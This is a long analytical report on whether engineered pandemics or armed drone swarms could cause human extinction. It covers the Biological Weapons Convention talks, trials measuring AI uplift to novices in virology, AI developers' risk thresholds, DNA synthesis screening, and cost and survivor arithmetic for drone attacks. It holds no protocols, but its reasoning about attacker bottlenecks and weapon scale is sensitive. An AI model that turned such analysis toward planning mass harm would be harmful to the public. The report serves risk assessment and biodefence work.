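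Most people who hold beliefs of this kind never act on them. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, wants people to stop having children so that humanity dies out peacefully. Others who look like omnicidal agents want some people to survive. Asahara expected his followers to live through the final war, so a disease that killed everyone would have defeated his purpose. Davies thinks that cults that really want to carry out omnicide are rare, but says more research is needed to establish how common they are. This research would be difficult because people seldom state such an aim openly, and someone who writes that everybody should die may not mean it.

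A government might also threaten a worldwide release to deter an attack on itself. Blowback would then no longer be a drawback, because the threat would be that everyone dies, including the attacker. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that mutually assured destruction could give states a reason to build such weapons in an unstable political environment, or if the Convention broke down. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes a scenario from the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute in Washington, in which the damage from COVID-19 leads many nations to make biological weapons a significant part of deterrence. The institute also presented an opposite scenario, in which fear of another pandemic leads states to cooperate.

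Deterrence of this kind is difficult in practice because a threat works only if the enemy knows about it, and a state that announced a biological arsenal would be admitting that it had broken the Convention. The Soviet Union kept its programme secret and so could gain little deterrence from it. A state might still hint at what it had, or leave the Convention.

Leaders who are losing a war may care less about what happens afterwards. If they expect to die or lose everything, they have less to fear from retaliation, and they may hope that a desperate act will force the enemy to stop. In his report on the misuse of AI, Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he surveys, and a government that expected a rival's AI to defeat it might reason the same way. The best historical test is Iraq, which had bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents in 1991 but lost the war without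 using them. However, the coalition left Saddam Hussein's government in power, and Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had authority to fire them if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad. Iraq's restraint therefore does not show what a government facing destruction would do.

Finally, a weapons or research programme could release a disease by accident. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed one person. In 1977, an influenza strain that had been absent for about 20 years reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to samples from the 1950s that many researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A similar accident at a programme working on more dangerous agents could be far worse.

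Of these motives, only omnicidal belief involves wanting extinction. A government that builds a deterrent hopes never to use it, a losing government wants to survive or take revenge, and nobody intends an accident. The scarcity of people who want everyone dead is therefore less reassuring than it seems. But people who do not want extinction would be less likely to cause it, because they have no reason to overcome the obstacles described in the previous section, such as isolated communities and natural resistance.

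### States or small actors

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones pose the greater danger. They imagine a chain of N steps between intending to cause a biological event and causing it, all of which an actor must pass.

*Who Should We Fear More* assumes that the N steps in the chain are independent, so an actor's chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. The model also assumes that power follows a power law, with many weak actors and very few strong ones. If n(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of passing one step, the expected number of them who complete the chain is n(x)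 × s(x)^N.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10,000 small actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing each step, and 10 powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance. Each actor tries once.

| Steps required | Expected successes, small actors | Expected successes, powerful actors | Small actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2 per cent |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13 per cent |
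| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58 per cent |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93 per cent |

When success requires many steps, nearly all the small actors fail along the way, and whoever succeeds is probably powerful. With fewer steps, the number of small actors matters more. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion with continuous distributions, finding that less powerful actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely perpetrators when the number of necessary steps falls. Technology can remove steps, for example when a company sells as a service something that people once had to do themselves. It can also make each step easier. With six steps, raising the small actors' chance of success at each from 10 to 30 per cent would raise their expected successes from 0.01 to 7.3, which is more than the powerful actors achieve.

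Sandberg and Nelson also consider steps of unequal difficulty, and find that the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do. Removing several easy steps may therefore change little, so counting the steps that technology has eliminated is a poor way to measure danger.

Some of the model's assumptions are weak. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since an expert who joins a group may help it with several at once. The shape of the curve and the distribution of power are convenient guesses, because there have been too few attacks to estimate either. The chain also starts with an actor who already intends harm, so the model does not cover whether powerful and weak actors are equally likely to form that intention. The history suggests that they are not, since the Soviet Union had far more capacity than any cult and is not known to have used its arsenal in war, while Aum attacked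 as soon as it could. The model also counts events without regard to their size, although one release by a state with a large programme might matter more for the risk of extinction than many by amateurs.

Weak actors can also gain access to the resources of strong ones. Ivins, if he was the culprit, was one man using the skills and materials of a national laboratory. In CTC Sentinel (2022), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, proxies backed by hostile states and people who experiment irresponsibly. Insiders and proxies may combine a state's capacity with the motives of a small group.

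### The Convention and its missing inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and nearly every state has joined it. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful or protective purposes do not justify. They also renounce weapons and equipment for delivering such agents in war, and they may not help anyone else obtain any of these. The main prohibition does not mention use, but members have since agreed that the convention rules it out. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to keep such weapons from terrorists and other private actors.

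The Convention has no inspectorate. During negotiations, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments thought biological weapons were of so little use that a ban without inspections was better than none. Compliance is also difficult to check because the ban depends mostly on purpose. A laboratory may lawfully keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine against it, so an inspector who found the microbe would still have to judge why it was there.

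Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. Supporters thought inspections would make cheating harder and riskier even if they missed some of it. Members now exchange voluntary yearly declarations, and any member can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging US-backed weapons work in Ukraine, but the Council declined to open an investigation.

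In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and had to continue into 2026 (Guthrie, 2025). By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but none of the text is binding until they accept all of it. They were still divided over whether countries may refuse to export biological materials and technology, an issue that NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested.

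Delegates had settled almost all of the passages on what future talks about verification might cover. They had disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about this. Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected to the direction of the draft in recent sessions. Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, nevertheless says his country wants a binding protocol with an effective means of verification. The two positions may be compatible, since a state can favour inspections and dislike other parts of the text, but they make it hard to tell what Russia would accept.

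The UN Secretary-General can start a separate procedure for investigating alleged use. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of the procedure's rules, which the General Assembly approved in 1990, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). An investigation begins only after a suspected attack and does not check whether anyone is building a weapon.

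The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the members' next five-yearly conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If they agree to the draft, another working group would then discuss verification, so inspections would still be some way off.

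## What AI changes for human attackers

People who worry about AI and biological weapons claim that AI lets unskilled people do what experts can already do, or that it lets experts do what nobody can yet do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes both claims in an essay quoted by Transformer. He fears that malicious but otherwise average people will gain an easy way to kill millions, and that experts will be able to cause more destruction than they could before.

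### Which claim bears on extinction

If AI gave many more people the skills of today's experts, there would be more potential attackers and probably more attacks. However, the diseases that experts already understand are mostly natural, and none of the natural ones has come close to killing everyone. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND (2026), studied worst cases at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 has about 7 million confirmed deaths, so the lower end of that range is about 70 million deaths. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99 per cent of people would survive it.

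A weapon that nobody can make today is more relevant to extinction than one that experts can already make, because it might not be subject to the limits that left survivors after every past epidemic. Wider access to existing skills still matters, because if experts ever produced something far worse than a natural disease, an AI that spreads expertise could bring it within reach of the few people who want everyone dead.

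*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten crisis exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons. The policies participants recommended depended heavily on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for existing threats or as a "game changer".

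### What models know about virology

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system, compared with using other resources such as the internet. Uplift is hard to measure directly, so researchers often start by measuring the AI's knowledge.

The most widely used test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in the laboratory. SecureBio asked three dozen leading experts to answer parts of it, and they scored 22 per cent on average. The latest large language models scored between 55 and 61 per cent in the spring of 2026, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

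Scores from different reports are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a newer AI model, counts 279 questions in the full test and leaves out the 172 that require images. It also states that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

A model's high score shows that it could give good advice, but the person asking still has to get that advice and use it. Scale AI, a US company, worked with SecureBio and university researchers to test novices who had a chatbot to help them. These novices consistently did better than those who had only internet search, and on several tests they did better than trained experts. They scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test.

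That is higher than the experts' 22 per cent, but only about half of what the models scored alone. People evidently failed to get much of the models' knowledge into their answers. Novices may have asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise correct answers. On a written test, they could easily close this gap by copying out the model's answers, but nobody can do laboratory work that way.

### The laboratory trial

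Only one large randomised trial has measured how AI affects novices' work in a physical laboratory. Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, ran it between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together modeled the production of a virus, and the virus used was harmless. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. The judges did not know each participant's group. The companies' safety filters were off,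 so the trial did not test them.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Both groups did much worse than expected.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8 per cent | 40.4 per cent |
| Forecast by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0 per cent | 27.0 per cent |
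| Result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

With only nine successes, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

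Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. Given their model and data, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval). If 20 per cent of people could complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate with AI would be 28 per cent, with a credible interval from 15 to 52 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

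Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group than of the non-AI group reached each stage in 21 cases. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with AI completed one of the core tasks, against 62.5 per cent of those without. But people who used AI more heavily did no better on that task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

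A modest gain on each task could still matter in a longer project. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attacker has to pass every step, so gains at each step multiply. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 at each of six independent steps, the chance of completing all six would rise by a factor of about 7.5. The trial does not show that this happens. Its only direct measure of several tasks in a row showed no gain, although a real gain could have gone undetected.

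The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. Five of the nine who succeeded had no AI, so his point applies at least as much to the internet as to chatbots.

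### What the transcripts showed

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the findings in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They argue that wrong advice from the models, as well as a lack of practical skill, held participants back.

Their clearest evidence comes from one task. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group reached the hands-on part with a workable approach. Only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, succeeded, so most seemed to have failed for lack of skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate among them at 41 per cent.

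The true effect of bad advice may be smaller than this suggests. The 29 who chose a workable approach may have been more careful or able than the others, who might have failed at the hands-on part anyway. Rodriguez and his colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper bound on the rate. They also found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on comparing the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that novices do better in the laboratory with the newer models.

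Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, but such trials lag behind the technology. The first one took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and helped to set up the trial. Four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared between the end of the experiment and the publication of its results six months later. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models people use now.

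### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

People disagree about the trial partly because they disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. If most of the difficulty in making a biological weapon lies in such skill, a chatbot can remove only a small part of that difficulty.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry to make a bomb, and conclude that much of what such a project requires can be put into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on producing a known virus. In their view, models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

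The conversations show what a model can explain, but not whether a novice could follow the explanation. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge the replies. Participants in the Active Site trial often could not, even with newer models than the three in these conversations. The bomb maker worked with chemicals, which, unlike pathogens, do not have to be kept alive.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera takes the opposite view, that instructions have been available for decades and the difficulty is in carrying them out. Biologists learn by repeated failure under someone more experienced, and a person working alone may take weeks to understand why an experiment failed, if they ever do. She adds that Aum Shinrikyo's specialists lacked experience of the particular work. She does not think the barrier is permanent. Automated laboratories can take over some of these skills, though experts still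 have to calibrate them for each new project.

Some of this dispute arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to refer to very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak place these skills on a scale from routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, to expert judgement, which takes years. They point out that US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer living things each year. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier but consider inexperience with basic techniques a weak one.

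The trial provides evidence for both sides of the debate about tacit knowledge. More than half of the participants without AI completed one task that the researchers had expected to be hard because it relied on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues, and the popularity of YouTube suggests that people can pick up some practical skill by watching. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had the equipment and materials. Anyone who dismisses the barrier has to explain this failure rate, but it does not prove that tacit knowledge protects us, because the bad advice found in the transcripts may have contributed to it.

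Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists, says in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. This inability offers less protection as models make fewer mistakes, and it offers the least against people who already have some training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people with advanced degrees in biology to gain more from AI than complete novices.

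Anthropic's tests partly support her. Scientists with doctorates worked much faster with its models than with the internet alone, and they wrote better plans for complex virology experiments. But every plan contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. When Anthropic asked biologists to plan a catastrophic agent with its Mythos model, human judges found flaws in even the best plans.

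### Weapons that nobody can yet make

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge. According to Transformer, people would need biological design tools to create new organisms. These are AI systems that work with biological molecules as chatbots work with text. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Finding one protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work, but AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million.

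Biological design tools are useful mainly to specialists. A reporter for the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the AlphaFold database and could make little of the result. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects this to change within a few years, as AI agents learn to operate the design tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Less skilled people could then use them too.

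The US National Academies reviewed the design tools in 2025 and found that existing ones could design fairly simple things such as single molecules, but not a new virus, and that the data needed to train a tool to design one did not exist. They recommended that the government watch for data and models that would change this conclusion, and assess the danger if they appeared. The assessment would have to consider the expertise, resources and intent that misuse requires, as well as what the model can do.

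Part of that conclusion soon needed revision. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete virus genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs worked. All 16 were bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people, and they killed the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Doctors already use some bacteriophages experimentally against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, so designing new ones could be valuable.

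The experiment showed that AI can compose an entire genome that functions, which nobody had done before. It is still a long way from a human pandemic agent:

- Bacteriophages have some of the smallest and best understood genomes of any virus.
- Bacteria grow overnight in a dish, so researchers can try many designs and keep the few that work. Nobody could test designs on human beings in this way.
- The researchers wanted viruses that would infect and kill bacteria. They did not try to predict how a virus would behave in the human body or in a population, which are much harder problems.

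The gap is even wider for extinction, because a pathogen would have to do far more than cause a pandemic. A designer who had solved every biological problem would still face isolated communities, protective equipment and people who changed their behaviour. The published evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that AI can already help experts make a weapon that could kill everyone. It better supports the claim that AI is making progress in that direction, but it cannot show how far that progress will go.

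Some evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons may exist but be unpublished. Testing this by making a weapon's components would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and the results would be dangerous to release. Publicly reported experiments have used harmless agents, and nobody has shown how far their results apply to dangerous ones.

### How developers classify their own models

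AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This was a precaution, since the companies had not found that the models would enable such people to do so.

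Anthropic has separate thresholds that roughly match the two claims about AI. In September 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for help with known weapons, but not the one for help with novel weapons, which is more relevant to extinction.

These classifications depend on the company's own judgement. Crossing a threshold brings costs and restrictions, which gives the company a reason to find that a model falls below it. The company may also have a reason to find the opposite, because it can benefit from appearing careful or from the impression that its models are powerful. The classifications determine when safeguards apply and are not estimates of how likely an attack is.

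A company that runs a model on its own computers can apply such safeguards, refusing requests and watching for misuse. But anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Guerra, explains that developers can no longer enforce their safety controls after release. Her team tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable in ability to the leading closed ones. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable open model. Guerra also calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let people and organisations run models without relying on another company. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway to an attack.

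### Defences

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to face the others.

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for models, including open ones, and managed access to sensitive systems |
| Control materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
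| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring the use of AI models, and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, identifying the attacker, and rapid response to an outbreak |

RAND's researchers expect different measures to work against different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A state or a well-funded group can work around more obstacles, so the aim is to make an attack harder and increase the chance of being caught. Deterrence would do little against someone who wants to die along with everyone else, but early warning and rapid response would still reduce the harm.

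Managed access means a company or laboratory checks who users are and gives the most sensitive abilities only to people with a legitimate need. This lets vaccine researchers use tools that would be dangerous if released to everyone. Monitoring is meant to detect patterns of requests that look harmless one by one but together suggest preparation for an attack.

Controls on materials have advanced furthest for synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers for ordinary research. Screening means checking what customers have ordered and whether they have a legitimate use for it. For years, suppliers did this voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how the US government moved from relying on industry practice to making rules, with support from both parties and the industry. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand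 are making similar efforts. Hopkins expects that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Organisations and people who receive federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will set the standards and test whether suppliers and screening systems meet them. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The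 policy takes full effect in October 2027.

An open letter published on 3 June 2026 called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory across the industry, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with the Nobel laureate David Baker. The letter, quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, warns of a real possibility that AI will "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want to misuse them.

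The AI companies had little to lose by asking for rules that fall mainly on another industry. But leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed the letter, which FAI scholars helped to organise, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want competitors to do the same. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on the subject.

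AI may also strengthen defences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior US policymakers, recommends using it to detect outbreaks, diagnose disease, develop medicines and trace the source of an attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

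Medicines, vaccines and early warning work against an epidemic whether it began with a novice, a state or nature. Participants in the exercises run by Shenk and colleagues ranked disease surveillance and early warning the most urgent need. In a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity, early warning would also give isolated communities time to close themselves off before the disease arrived.

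## Whether armed drones and robots could kill everyone

Arguments about drones often start with how many would be needed, because somebody has to build and deliver every armed machine. A drone is any craft or vehicle without a crew, though most of this debate concerns small flying ones. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin works out how many it would take to kill everyone, using prices from about 2018.

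### One drone for each person

Turchin assumes that each drone destroys itself in the attack, so it can kill only one person. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion. The cheapest small drones with a camera cost about $30 each, which gives:

10 billion × $30 = $300 billion

He considers this too much even for a superpower. The largest military projects cost more than $100 billion over several years, and he takes that figure as the most a superpower would pay for such a weapon. The price would then have to fall to $10:

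10 billion × $10 = $100 billion

Turchin thinks mass production could achieve this. He uses a rule of thumb that an item's cost falls about sevenfold when factories make a thousand times as many, so a drone that costs a little under $10 in bulk would cost about $1.30. That lower price depends on the thousandfold increase in production. Turchin cites a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021, and a thousand times that number is 67 billion, or about eight for every person alive.

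Felix Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, puts the price of the small explosive drones used in Ukraine at $500 each. At that price, one for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $4.1 trillion, more than all governments spend on their armed forces in a year.

The number of weapons is a poor guide to the number of deaths. There are about a billion firearms in the world, and manufacturers make billions of cartridges a year, but someone has to aim each gun, and very few people would help to kill everyone. Autonomous weapons could reduce the number of willing people needed.

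### What the simple sum leaves out

Turchin describes this model as oversimplified, because it ignores defences and the attacker's motives and assumes that every drone arrives and kills.

The small drones he priced could fly for about 10 minutes, which limited their range to 1 or 2 kilometres. An attacker would need about 13 million release points to bring all the land outside Antarctica within 2 kilometres of one. Around half of humanity lives on about 1 per cent of the land, so a small share of those points would cover many people. But extinction also requires killing the few who live far from anyone else, and most of the effort would go on them.

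The drones' weight would also make them hard to transport. At 100 grams each, a billion drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and Turchin thinks only large cargo ships could carry them. Enough drones for one per person would weigh 820,000 tonnes. Turchin expects later drones to fly as far as 1,000 kilometres, or to travel most of the way aboard larger drones, but he thinks the most remote islands might still be out of reach.

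Many drones would also fail. Choussat reports that 75 per cent of drones of some types in use today never reach their targets. If each drone had an independent 25 per cent chance of killing its target, and an attacker sent n drones after each person without checking the results, the share of people who survived would be 0.75^n.

| Drones per person | Total drones | Cost at $10 each | Expected survivors |
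|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 billion | $82 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 4 | 33 billion | $330 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 82 billion | $820 billion | 460 million |
| 40 | 330 billion | $3.3 trillion | 82,000 |
| 80 | 660 billion | $6.6 trillion | About 1 |

Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of when extinction becomes more likely than not starts at about 80,000 survivors, and reducing the population to that number would take 40 drones per person here. An attacker who could see who was still alive, and send more drones only after those people, would need an average of four per person, but tracking billions of scattered people would be a huge task. Both figures also assume that everyone is equally easy to find. Survivors of the first drones would mostly be the people hardest to reach, so later drones would succeed less often.

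Turchin thinks few people could hide for long. He expects people sheltering in basements to last only a few days, and only a few thousand people to have really good protection, such as a submarine. He allows hundreds of drones for each person in a bunker, warship or defended base. He counts only millions of such people, so this adds about a billion drones, a small part of the total.

However, the drones would have to outlast the people in hiding. A drone that breaks down or runs out of power is useless until somebody repairs or recharges it. Turchin says a serious threat would require drones that can operate alone for days to years, including in bad weather, and that their moving parts may be more fragile than a phone. People who outlasted the drones would find farmland and most buildings intact, which would make recovery easier than after a nuclear war.

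### Turchin's conditions

Turchin turns the common objections into conditions that would have to hold before drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe. His summary lists four:

- Artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) arrives late compared with simpler AI and manufacturing. Otherwise, far more capable AI might appear before anyone had built the swarms.
- Drones become very cheap. The summary sets the limit at $1 each, while a later passage says they must cost less than $10 and perhaps less than $1.
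- Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones.
- Military rivalry leads states to build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

He adds in the body of the paper that the drones would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with larger drones carrying them.

He concludes that drones alone could cause extinction but are unlikely to. States would have to build enormous stockpiles, and an accidental command would then have to send the drones against everyone. He puts the chance at about 1 per cent. He does not derive this figure from the model or say what period it covers, so it probably means only that he considers the danger small but not negligible.

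Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war than to kill everyone by themselves. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease could reach remote populations, and drones could kill people who were scattered or lightly protected. If drones alone killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would remain and humanity could survive, but in a wider catastrophe drones might kill the remaining survivors or destroy the technology they needed to recover. This argument is more plausible than the one about drones alone, but it relies on disease to reach the most isolated people, so the doubts about whether a disease could do that apply here too.

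### A hangar full of insect-sized drones

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a more alarming view than Turchin because they reverse his first condition and expect AI to become very capable soon. They think AI's help with research could make drone swarms far more dangerous. They write that enough deadly, insect-sized autonomous drones to match every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. A state or group might therefore build such a force quickly and in secret.

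They allow 16 cubic centimetres for each drone, so 10 billion would take up 160,000 cubic metres and fit in their example hangar, which holds about 250,000. But they also give a drone's dimensions as about 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, or 32 cubic centimetres. At that size, 10 billion drones would take up about 320,000 cubic metres and need a second hangar, which hardly affects their argument.

The larger problem is that nobody can make these drones. Engineers have built winged robots as small as a bumblebee, but Turchin noted that RoboBee, one of the best known, could not carry an effective battery or computer. For the hangar claim to hold, a drone this small would have to carry its own power, find people without help and fly in ordinary weather, and factories would have to make billions of them cheaply without anyone noticing.

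MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advances on this scale from a "technology explosion", in which AI takes over the work of human researchers and a century of progress happens in less than a decade. If they are right, today's limits on batteries and manufacturing are a poor basis for predicting what will be possible in the 2030s. The swarm may remain infeasible for a long time if research speeds up much less than they expect.

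The hangar example also shows only that the drones would be easy to store. They would still have to travel from one building to every inhabited place, and very small machines can carry little energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not explain how the drones would get there. They list drone swarms among several technologies that could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, including extinction, but do not claim that swarms alone would kill everyone.

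### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

The public debate began with *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, released in 2017. In the film, tiny autonomous drones recognise and kill their victims, including activists and politicians. A salesman claims that $25 million worth of them could kill half the people in a city. For a city of a million people, that would be $50 per victim, close to the price in Turchin's first calculation.

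Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, replied within weeks. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction", with a slick production that hid its leaps of logic. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions to which he objected:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
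- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He accepted that much of the technology existed, but doubted that governments would build it on this scale and then lose control of it.

Russell and colleagues including Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, published a rebuttal, part of which appears in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). They argued that a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons that need no individual supervision, and that this is an inescapable consequence of autonomy. In response to Scharre's doubts about mass production, they noted that factories were already making the Switchblade, a small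 American anti-personnel drone, in quantity. According to Turchin, they also argued that states have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult and that terrorists could obtain many drones.

The argument from autonomy is right that an army of a million autonomous drones might need only a few people to obey orders, while an army of a million soldiers needs a million. But the people who launch the drones must still buy or build them, so autonomy removes only one of the limits on an army's size. The Switchblade is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is much larger than the drones in the film and relies on a soldier to choose the target.

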